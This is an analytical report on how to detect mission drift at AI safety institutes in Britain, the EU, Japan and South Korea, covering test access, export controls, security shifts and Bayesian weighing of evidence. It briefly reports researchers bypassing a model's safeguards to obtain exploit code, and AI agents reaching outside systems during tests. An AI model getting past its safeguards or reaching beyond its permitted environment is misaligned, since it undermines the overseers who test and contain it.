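An observer could tell a temporary gap from a lasting one by keeping a log of every major model release. The log would record whether the institute tested each model before release, how many days the institute had, and whether the developer switched off safeguards or let testers read the model's reasoning. A fall in the share of models tested over a year would show capacity loss even if every company still called itself a partner. The Cabinet Office's September statement that the institute "continues to collaborate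 closely" with Anthropic was compatible with the loss of access to Mythos 5.1, so such statements are a poor substitute for the log.

Restricted access could also distort the evidence from publications. The institute can always download open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, but American companies can withhold their closed models. If the institute lost access to those closed models again for several months, it might publish mostly on Chinese ones. An outsider could then wrongly conclude that the focus on China was a political decision.

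A legal right to test models would help, but less than one might expect. The AI Office's powers apply to companies that offer a model in the EU. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the office probably could not have demanded access either. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. The Commission warned in response that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), but it had no power to overrule the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also needed an offer from Anthropic to get access to an earlier Mythos model.

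A legal right would matter most when a company wants to sell a model in Europe but would prefer that nobody test it. Britain has no such right, and the changes to its cyber security bill that Butcher described in October would not create one. They would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI.

The other institutes without powers face the same risk. The official's reason for the American policy, that the developers are American, would also apply to testers in Seoul, Tokyo or Berlin. South Korea's agreement with OpenAI provides for joint work on safety tests, but the company could hardly share models for that work if the American government had told it to withhold them.

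Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute should develop work that depends less on early access, such as research on verifying what AI developers do and tracing the actions of AI agents. That would be a sensible adaptation if the institute continued to test whatever models it could get. If it gave up pre-release testing because access had become too unreliable, a temporary American decision would have led to a lasting change in the institute's mission.

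## Did these bodies move toward security because AI changed or because politics did?

An AI safety body that does more work on cyber attacks may be drifting from its mission, or applying it to a risk that has grown. Suppose an institute moves 30 of its 100 testers to cyber work. It might do so because models have learned to break into company networks, or because a new minister prefers subjects that sound like national defence. The headcount and most of the publications would look the same either way.

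Ideally one would know whether the body would have made the same move if the models had improved under the old government, or if the government had changed while the models stayed as they were. Nobody can rerun 2025 and 2026 to find out, but three tests help:

- Order: did the shift come before or after the jump in what AI could do? A jump cannot explain a shift that came first, unless officials saw it coming.
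- Other risks: did the body keep its other work? A growing cyber threat is a reason to add cyber work, and perhaps to take some staff from elsewhere, but not to declare another risk off limits.
- Comparison: did bodies facing the same models under different governments move the same way? If so, the models are a likelier cause than any one government's politics.

### The order of events

In this timeline, a "shift" is a step toward security by a government or its AI safety body.

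| Date | Event | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Labour replaces the Conservatives in Britain | Politics |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump returns to the US presidency | Politics |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris AI summit | Politics |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | Shift |
| May 2025 | Friedrich Merz becomes German chancellor | Politics |
| June 2025 | Lee Jae-myung becomes president of South Korea | Politics |
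| October 2025 | Sanae Takaichi becomes prime minister of Japan | Politics |
| December 2025 | Takaichi orders a larger institute, citing AI security | Shift |
| April 2026 | Anthropic presents Claude Mythos Preview | Capability |
| May 2026 | South Korea publishes a plan against AI-enabled attacks | Shift |
| 8 June 2026 | Germany decides to found an institute | Shift |
| 12–30 June 2026 | US export control on two Anthropic models | Access |
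| 21 June 2026 | Press reports Japan's draft revised AI plan | Shift |
| 16 July 2026 | South Korea announces its own cyber model | Shift |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham's government moves the UK institute to the Cabinet Office | Politics |
| Summer 2026 | AI agents from several companies reach outside systems during tests | Capability |
| From September 2026 | AI-assisted attacks rise sharply | Capability |

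Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a change in AI capability. It drew attention because it could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, according to the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026), in *[K-미토스②] 앤트로픽이 당긴 방아쇠…막오른 국산 AI 보안 경쟁*. In the UK institute's tests, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But AI's hacking skills had been improving for years, so officials who followed the institute's tests could have decided on more security work well before April 2026.

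Britain renamed its institute soon after the politics changed, but the institute's published work changed at about the same time as the models. The renaming came almost fourteen months before Mythos, so it cannot have been a response to that model. It came three days after US Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". In an article about planned dismissals at the American institute, Axios cited the British decision as another sign of the same change in mood. The UK institute's published cyber work increased sharply only in March 2026, shortly before Mythos appeared. Its staff often test models before release, so they may have known about the jump in capability before the public did.

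Germany decided to found its institute about two months after Mythos, but its commitment dated from the 2024 Seoul summit. The German parliament's lobby register dates a campaign by KIRA, a centre for AI risks, to March 2025 under the heading "AI Security Institute", and Pralle and colleagues mention a proposal by researchers from October that year. Merz's government had been in office for eleven months before Mythos without acting on the idea. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the issue gained wider attention during a debate about attackers using Mythos against the German financial system. Mythos probably explains why the government acted that summer and started with cybersecurity, but it doesn't explain why Germany wanted an institute in the first place.

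Japan is a less clear case. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft revision of the national AI plan highlights AI-enabled cyber attacks, with Mythos in mind. The government had reopened the plan after only about six months because the technology was advancing quickly. But Takaichi had already cited AI security in December 2025, two months after taking office and four months before Mythos, so the political push came before the model that seemed to justify it.

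None of this proves what caused what. A government that already wanted a security institute could have used Mythos as a pretext. Governments can also announce decisions months after making them. Japan's draft became public nine days after the export control, but officials must have started writing it earlier. With only a handful of countries, a coincidence or two could produce much of the pattern. The order of events is more useful for ruling explanations out. For example, Mythos came too late to explain the British name. Dated internal papers, such as the briefing a minister read before deciding, would be much better evidence of motive.

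### Which risks did the bodies drop?

In February 2025 British ministers ruled out work on bias. No advance in AI had made biased models less of a problem, so a growing cyber threat could justify the exclusion only if it freed staff for cyber work. But the institute had published almost nothing on bias, so there were probably few staff to free, which makes a political or presentational motive more likely. The institute's other work looks more like a response to changing technology, since it kept studying persuasion and published much more on loss of control.

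As far as its published texts show, Japan cut nothing. The draft revised plan includes measures against false information, such as support for technology that detects AI-generated content.

The German institute had no earlier work to cut. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* lists two main aims, protecting against cyber attacks and ensuring that models do not become dangerous for humanity. The motto in heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) is that AI must remain controllable, which suggests a concern broader than cybersecurity.

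The incidents of summer 2026, which involved models from Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, make this test harder to apply. Studying how a model reached outside systems is work on both cyber attacks and loss of control. An institute that had kept to its 2023 interest in loss of control would have done more cyber work in 2026 without any minister asking for it.

### The same models under different governments

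Between April and July 2026, Germany, Japan and South Korea all took new steps against AI-enabled attacks. Germany had a conservative-led coalition, Japan had a conservative leader and South Korea had a liberal one. None of the three had changed government since Mythos appeared. Party politics therefore explains the timing poorly, and exposure to the same models explains it better.

But all three, like Britain, are American allies. They were dealing with the same American administration as well as the same models, so their agreement doesn't separate the effects of the technology from those of American policy. A government outside those alliances, such as India's, would make a cleaner comparison, but the Indian institute's founding announcement lists no risks against which to measure a shift.

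The treatment of bias shows how bodies can move in the same direction without a technical cause. British ministers gave discrimination lower priority in February 2025, and independent experts did the same in the third draft of the EU's code of practice in March. No new finding about biased models explains either change. A shared political climate might explain them, or a shared view among specialists that extreme risks should come first.

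The governments also chose different remedies. Germany founded an evaluator, Japan's draft stressed cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, and South Korea paid companies to build a model. Mythos can explain why all three were worried at once, but their remedies depended more on what each country already had and whom it trusted.

### The June 2026 export control

A third explanation combines technology and politics. Once the best models matter for defence, a government that depends on foreign ones has reason to fear losing access to them, which may push it toward building its own.

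Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

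According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. For governments abroad, the more important lesson was that Washington could cut off access overnight over a dispute about one company's safeguards.

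The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided they transferred no technology or source code. The order treated remote access to a model as an export. The department relied partly on rules meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. It treated allies no better than rivals, even though the UK institute's staff had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

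On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to future models with abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, so lifting the controls did not restore their earlier access.

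Germany made its decision four days before this control, and the British renaming came sixteen months earlier, so fear of the control cannot explain either. But worry about access began somewhat before the control. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview from the start, and the German government did not initially receive it.

### South Korea's cyber model project

South Korea is the best example of the access explanation, because its government changed its approach after the control. In May 2026 the science ministry published a plan for companies and the state to share and fix flaws found by AI. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had joined Glasswing, so they were counting on an American model. The control disrupted their participation. 이 reports that the government officially stressed the need for its own cybersecurity model only after that.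 President Lee said the country should prepare on the assumption that it would lose access. He warned against relying on another country to guard South Korea's security when that country could suddenly open the door.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced the project on 16 July, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026). Developers would further train existing Korean models on security data. *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026) reports that Bae wanted the public sector to start using the result before the end of 2026. He also said that governments would probably tighten their control of frontier models, which he described as "almost like nuclear weapons".

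On 3 September the ministry chose a group of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud over a rival group led by SK Telecom (The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026)). The government is to provide up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, but it will review an interim model after five months and then decide whether to continue. The ministry planned to sign the contract in late September, so the review should fall around February 2027, after Bae's deadline for putting the model into use.

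Security was one of several aims. Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry gave 30 points for technical ability and experience, 30 for development goals and 40 for "marketability and impact". Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, said the government had to decide whether it wanted to use domestic models or build a world-class cyber AI (박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*). Those aims conflict if a foreign open-weight model would be a better starting point. 박 (2026), in *[사이버보안, 패러다임 전환]〈3〉보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야*, explained that by late November the project also needed a clearer plan for sharing the profits, because the security companies in the group hold data that the model needs and have little reason to give it away.

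Companies also benefit from the argument about access. Jeon Eun-sook of LG CNS, a member of the winning group, said people had asked why it would build a model when it could use Mythos. She answered that export controls kept recurring and that a country could not leave its cybersecurity to others (남 (2026), in *"해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*). She may well be right, but her company would have reason to say this even if she were wrong.

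South Korea also wanted domestic AI before the control existed. Its national foundation model project began in June 2025, the month Lee took office, and aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The control seems to have made an existing policy more urgent and added a cyber component to it.

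Bae thinks a true rival to Mythos would require about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, and the cyber project is small by comparison. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government now plans to buy that many chips in 2027. The government would invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for chips and 0.8 trillion for training data, and participating companies would have to match the investment.

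All of this is the science ministry's industrial and security policy, and neither 이 nor The Korea Herald mentions a role for the Korean AI safety institute. The five-month review could give it one, because someone has to judge whether the interim model deserves more public support. The institute's evaluators would be an obvious choice, though such work risks redirecting the institute from its mission.

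### The best case for each explanation

Better AI is the best explanation for the growth in cyber testing. Cyber attacks were in the British institute's remit from 2023, but it published little on them until models became good at them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, with attackers using AI to work faster and more cheaply rather than in new ways. A safety institute that had kept its 2024 mix of work would have neglected part of its mission. This explanation fails only for changes that came before models had these skills or had nothing to do with cyber attacks, above all the exclusion of bias.

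Politics explains those changes better. Three days is too short to plan a renaming, but the British government had known since the American election of November 2024 that Washington's attitude to AI safety would change. Kyle said he had watched the institute's security work for months and wanted an honest name. That is compatible with a political explanation, because it explains why he thought the old name was inaccurate but not why he replaced it that week. He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which nobody had assigned to the institute. Ruling it out saved no staff or money, so it makes most sense as a political message. On the same day, at the same Munich conference, Vance accused European governments of retreating from free speech.

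Fear of losing access explains why a government that could use the best model would pay for a weaker one, which the other two explanations do not. Bae himself said South Korea's existing models were not good enough to deal with the threat. The United States had already lifted the control when he announced the project, which might suggest the fear was exaggerated. But the UK institute's temporary loss of access in September makes Lee's advice to prepare for being cut off look reasonable.

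Germany may offer a better test, because its institute has yet to choose most of its subjects. If the government extends the work to biological weapons and loss of control as models improve in those areas, that would favour changes in AI as the explanation. If the government keeps the institute to cybersecurity while its own experts warn about other dangers, politics would be the more likely reason. In October 2026 the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

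## How should indicators that disagree be combined?

The indicators for a single body often disagree. Between February 2025 and October 2026 the British government ruled out work on bias at its institute, planned a slightly smaller budget for it and then announced a much larger one. The institute's technical staff grew, but in September 2026 it lost early access to some American models. Adding up the signs for and against drift would give them equal weight, even though a government can rename an institute in a day but might need years to rebuild a team it had closed.

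An indicator deserves more weight if it would be hard to produce just for show, impossible to undo quickly, and unusual in a body whose mission had not changed.

| Act | Cost of doing it for show | Time needed to undo it | Frequency without drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming a body | Very low | Days | Fairly common |
| Threatening to use a legal power | Very low | None | Common |
| Raising a budget | High | One budget round | Common |
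| Closing a research team | High | A year or more | Rare |

On 11 September 2026, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would have had reason to say this whether it meant to use these powers or hoped never to. The formal requests the AI Office sent in August are better evidence that it meant to act, because its staff then had to deal with replies from more than 30 companies.

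An observer has to weigh each indicator separately for each form of drift, because even an expensive act can be uninformative about some forms. The British institute's extra £120 million, for example, is good evidence against capacity loss but almost no evidence about narrowing.

Unchanged wording is also weak evidence. On 30 November 2026, the UK institute posted de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the prime minister on a web page that still described the institute as part of DSIT, four months after it had moved to the Cabinet Office. Its staff may also leave an outdated list of research areas online.

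### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against mission drift. It is the probability of the observation if the mission has changed, divided by its probability if the mission has not changed. A ratio above 1 favours drift, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

The ratio tells an observer how far to revise an earlier judgement, using a form of Bayes' rule:

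posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an institute is abandoning its work on loss of control. The government then renames the institute. Later, it either closes the team doing this work or continues to fund the work and publish the results. The numbers are illustrative.

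| Observation | Probability if the work is being abandoned | Probability if it is not | Ratio | Chance of abandonment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | – | – | 30% |
| Renaming | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 46% |
| Renaming, then the team closes | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 90% |
| Renaming, then the work is still published and funded | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 20% |

The probabilities in the last two rows are for the later event alone. In this example, a government that was abandoning the work would close the team only half the time, since it could instead keep the team and give it other tasks. The closure is still strong evidence because a government that was continuing the work would rarely close the team. Continued funding and publication outweigh the renaming, so the observer ends up less worried than at the start. The British institute's work on loss of control after February 2025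 fits this last case.

The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 10%, the renaming and closure together raise the probability to 69%, and with a prior of 50% they raise it to 95%. If the work continues instead, the probabilities fall to 6% and 36%. People who disagree about the prior can therefore still agree on the direction and size of the change.

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines for using this method in process tracing, which explains a single case by testing rival explanations against the evidence. It suggests starting with equal priors, trying several priors, or publishing only the ratios and letting readers supply their own priors.

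They also warn against comparing a hypothesis with its bare negation. "The institute is not abandoning this work" could mean that nothing has changed, or that the government has moved the work elsewhere. A transfer is realistic in Britain because the new National Agentic Security Unit also deals with AI systems that escape control. Suppose the observer splits the 70% chance of no abandonment into 60% for no change and 10% for a transfer, and thinks that after a transfer there would be a 50% chance of the government closing the team. After the renaming and closure, the chance of abandonment is then 79% instead of 90%, and the chance of a transfer is 13%.

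### What the numbers are good for

Nobody can measure the 0.8 or the 0.4 in the example, and a critic can fairly object that the calculation makes guesses look like science. Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning such numbers in qualitative research involves a good deal of arbitrariness, but they still find it useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who disagree about the British renaming might find that they both put its probability under drift at 0.8, but disagree about how likely it was if the government had no plan to change the institute's work, with one saying 40% and the other 10%. They could then look at how often governments rename agencies without changing their work.

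Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, as with sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The renaming weighs 3 decibels and the closure of the team 10. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence, so even the closure is far from decisive by itself. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel. An error of one decibel in either direction would move the 46% to about 40% or 52%, so it would be more honest to report it as "roughly even".

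The logic also helps people who don't use numbers. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, Bennett (2022) says their work gives clear guidance on avoiding errors even to those who prefer to reason informally. Informal users can sort signs into weak, moderate and strong, as long as they judge each sign by how likely it would be under each explanation.

Fairfield and Charman's advice to treat the evidence as "the source said X", rather than as X itself, is especially important for official statements. Kyle promised that the British institute's work would not change, but a minister who was changing it would have had nearly as much reason to make the same promise. If the probability of that promise were 0.9 with drift and 0.95 without, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95, and a 30% prior probability of drift would fall to 29%. Beaumont's later remark that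 the institute had shifted to a more focused remit is more informative, because it contradicted the minister's account.

### One decision, three signs

When a government renames an institute, a minister gives a speech, officials issue a press release and staff edit the website. Giving each of these a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplying them yields 8, which would raise the 30% prior to 77%. But the speech and the edit follow almost automatically once the government has chosen the new name, whatever its reasons. Once the press release has been counted, their ratios are close to 1, so the probability should still be about 46%.

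The general rule is to judge each new item in light of the items already counted. The same rule shows when to count part of a text separately. Kyle's speech in Munich mostly repeated the press release, but he also warned about losing control of AI, which the release did not mention. Nobody could have predicted that warning from the release, so it counts as additional evidence.

The same problem arose with better evidence in November 2026. The UK institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about loss of control, he read passages of their letter aloud to a committee of MPs, and his office issued a press release. Together, these count as only one sign that the institute still works on this risk. Byrne, an MP who questioned Burnham at the hearing, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that an AI safety report published two weeks earlier had already set out many of the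 principles Burnham adopted. The institute may therefore have influenced him less than the dates of the letter and the hearing suggest.

Indicators can also depend on one another. More money usually leads to more staff, so hiring after a budget increase adds little information. The growth of Britain's technical team is more informative, because the budget planned at the time gave no reason to expect it.

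### Delays

A decision affects the indicators at different times. In Britain, the institute published its first blog post on crime about five months after Kyle announced the criminal misuse team, and it published its comparison of open and closed models seventeen months after he told it to test both. In Japan, four months after the prime minister ordered a large expansion, the institute's staff had not grown.

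These cases suggest waiting until the next budget to judge funding, about a year to judge staffing, and up to eighteen months to judge publications. These periods are rough guides, since a minister can freeze recruitment overnight and a short blog post takes much less time than an experiment with thousands of participants.

Ignoring publication delays can make drift look less likely than it is. Suppose an institute secretly closes its persuasion team in January. Papers finished before the closure will still be appearing in June. If the chance of a new paper that month is 0.7 after a closure and 0.9 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.78, and seeing one lowers a 30% suspicion of closure only to 25%. A paper a year later is much better evidence that the team still exists. If a closed team had only a 0.1 chance of producing one by then, the ratio would be 0.11, and the paper would lower the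 same 30% suspicion to about 5%.

Delays can also make a body appear to have drifted when it has not. Even a determined regulator would have issued no fines in the AI Office's first four months, because investigations take longer than that.

### Silence

A body's failure to mention a risk is strong evidence that it has dropped the risk only if it would probably have mentioned it otherwise. Britain's press release on the renaming left out loss of control, but short announcements leave out a lot. If the release had a 0.9 chance of omitting a dropped risk and a 0.6 chance of omitting one that remained, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. If an institute's annual report normally has a chapter on each risk, a missing chapter is stronger evidence. If the chances of omission were 0.9 for a dropped risk and 0.05 for one that remained, the ratio would be 18, enough to raise the probability that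 the risk was dropped from 30% to 89%.

Information is often missing for a reason. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's research centre, 2008) gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income. No statistical test can reveal this pattern from the incomplete data alone. Publication counts have the same problem, because AI safety bodies often keep their chemical and biological work secret.

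A lack of publications is more informative when a body has committed to a deadline. Burnham's office said the UK institute would publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If nothing had appeared by then, the institute would have missed a commitment, whereas a week without blog posts is almost uninformative.

### Coders who disagree

Several indicators require people to sort publications or job advertisements into classes. Hayes and Krippendorff argue in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that conclusions from such data can be trusted only after someone has shown that the coding is reliable. They propose Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

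The percentage of matching codes can be misleading when a class is rare. Suppose two coders each put 10 of 100 posts under cyber, but only five are the same posts. They agree on 90 posts, but 85 of those are posts that neither coder put under cyber. They disagree on 10, while random coding in the same proportions would produce about 18 disagreements, so alpha is only about 0.45. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-analysis software, lists 0.667, 0.8 and 0.9 as possible minimum values, all of which are higher than this result.

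The manual also recommends having enough material for each class to produce at least five agreements by chance. The 97 British blog posts are too few to meet this standard for any class of risk. If two coders each assigned 20 posts at random to loss of control, the largest class, they would agree on about four. For cyber, with 10 posts, they would agree on about one. A reliable check would need a larger sample, which could come from coding every research paper separately or combining the output of several institutes. Until then, only large differences between classes deserve much confidence.

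### A single score or a profile?

Combining all the indicators into a drift score from 0 to 10 would be convenient. According to the OECD handbook, a single number is easier to understand than many separate indicators, makes it easier to follow a country over time, and attracts attention from journalists and politicians. If an institute's score fell from 8 to 5, it would probably face questions that a long table would not prompt.

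The same handbook says that weights are value judgements and that giving every indicator the same weight is also a choice. It warns that entering related indicators separately counts their common content more than once. For example, if an observer replaced one of six equally weighted indicators with a speech, a press release and a web edit about the same decision, each with the same weight as the others, that decision's share of the score would rise from 17% to 38%.

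Averages also let a strength in one area hide a failure in another. Suppose two institutes are each marked out of 10 for how well they have avoided narrowing, redirection and capacity loss. One gets 7, 7 and 7, and the other gets 10, 10 and 1. Both average 7, although the second has almost lost the ability to do its job. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three marks and takes the cube root, lowers the second institute's score to 4.6. That is an improvement, but a reader still couldn't tell from the score whether the institute was short of staff or had changed its purpose.

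Some official figures already use combined totals that can hide a cut to one part. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office gave a single figure, £500 million, for new Budget spending on model testing, AI-based cyber defence and the security of local public services. A later government could halve the testing money and still report a larger total by spending more on cyber defence.

A profile avoids this by reporting each form of drift separately. It is also more useful for deciding what to do, because capacity loss may call for more money or better access to models, whereas a redirection requires a political decision about the body's purpose. A profile cannot rank countries, but a ranking would mean little anyway when the bodies are as different as a regulator and a six-person evaluation team.

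### The profile applied to four bodies

This profile covers the period to early December 2026. High confidence means different kinds of evidence agree and no missing item seems likely to overturn the finding. Medium means the evidence mostly agrees, but one missing item could change the finding. Low means there is too little evidence for more than a provisional answer.

| Body | Form of drift | Finding | Confidence | Missing data |
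| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Narrowing | Yes, in the remit: ministers excluded bias. Little visible change in the work | High | Staff time by risk, especially before 2025 |
| UK | Redirection | None shown: new tasks mostly concern safety, and publications still cover more than security | Medium | Secret work; who directs the institute's head |
| UK | Capacity loss | None lasting: staff and funding grew, and the loss of access was temporary | Medium | Years covered by the £120 million; a log of tests before release |
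| EU | Narrowing | None shown: information requests covered copyright as well as safety and security | Medium | Specialists and investigations by risk |
| EU | Redirection | None shown: enforcement powers grew alongside support for companies | Low | Money and staff for promotion and enforcement; results of the first cases |
| EU | Capacity loss | None shown: staff grew from a weak start, but duties grew too | Medium | Comparable staff counts; funding for the 40 planned posts |
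| Japan | Narrowing | None shown: benchmarks cover bias and false information as well as security | Medium | Staff and spending by subject |
| Japan | Redirection | Unclear: pilots that promote AI use also develop safety tests | Low | Share of the budget spent on pilots; the work of company secondees |
| Japan | Capacity loss | None shown: the institute started weak and has begun new tests | Medium | Current headcount; progress toward 60 staff by March 2027 |
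| Korea | Narrowing | Unclear: the institute has published too little to compare | Low | Evaluations by risk and year |
| Korea | Redirection | None shown: competitiveness was among its stated aims from the start | Low | Any role in selecting domestic models for support |
| Korea | Capacity loss | Unclear: it has six evaluators, but no earlier number for comparison | Low | Evaluators in 2024 and 2025; yearly budget |

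"None shown" is a weaker finding than "none", especially where confidence is low. Most of the missing data is ordinary management information, so a parliamentary question or a request to the body could supply much of it.

The entry on British capacity holds only if the institute has regained access to models. The Cabinet Office said on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, but it did not name them. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra, published later, is firmer evidence of access, but only to OpenAI's models.

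Two staff figures for the EU could easily give a false impression of decline. Virkkunen said in June 2026 that the AI Office's safety unit had more than 40 people. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Some people may have left, but the figures may also count different groups. An observer should use a series from one source or ask the Commission to explain the difference.

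### A procedure to repeat each year

An outside observer with a few weeks to spare could repeat the assessment like this:

1. Choose a fixed date and save copies of the founding text, the current remit, and the pages on research and staffing. Record which baseline applies to each form of drift, and add a second baseline if a legislature has changed the mandate.
2. Before looking at the new evidence, write down the rival explanations. Include a transfer of work to another body, and note what each explanation would lead one to expect.
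3. Collect the same six kinds of evidence every year. For bodies that rely on voluntary access, also list every major model release and whether they tested the model beforehand.
4. Have two people code publications and job advertisements independently. Publish alpha along with the counts, and combine classes or add material if the sample is too small.
5. Group all signs that come from the same decision. Set aside those for which it is too early to expect a result, with a date for checking them again.
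6. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each group, or label it weak, moderate or strong. Try at least two priors and two sets of ratios, and report any finding that depends on the choice.
7. Fill in the profile and ask the body for the missing data. Treat a refusal as evidence only if similar bodies normally publish the information.
8. Compare the result with the previous year's profile and publish both. If a new explanation has come up, recalculate the earlier results as well, and keep the old version available.
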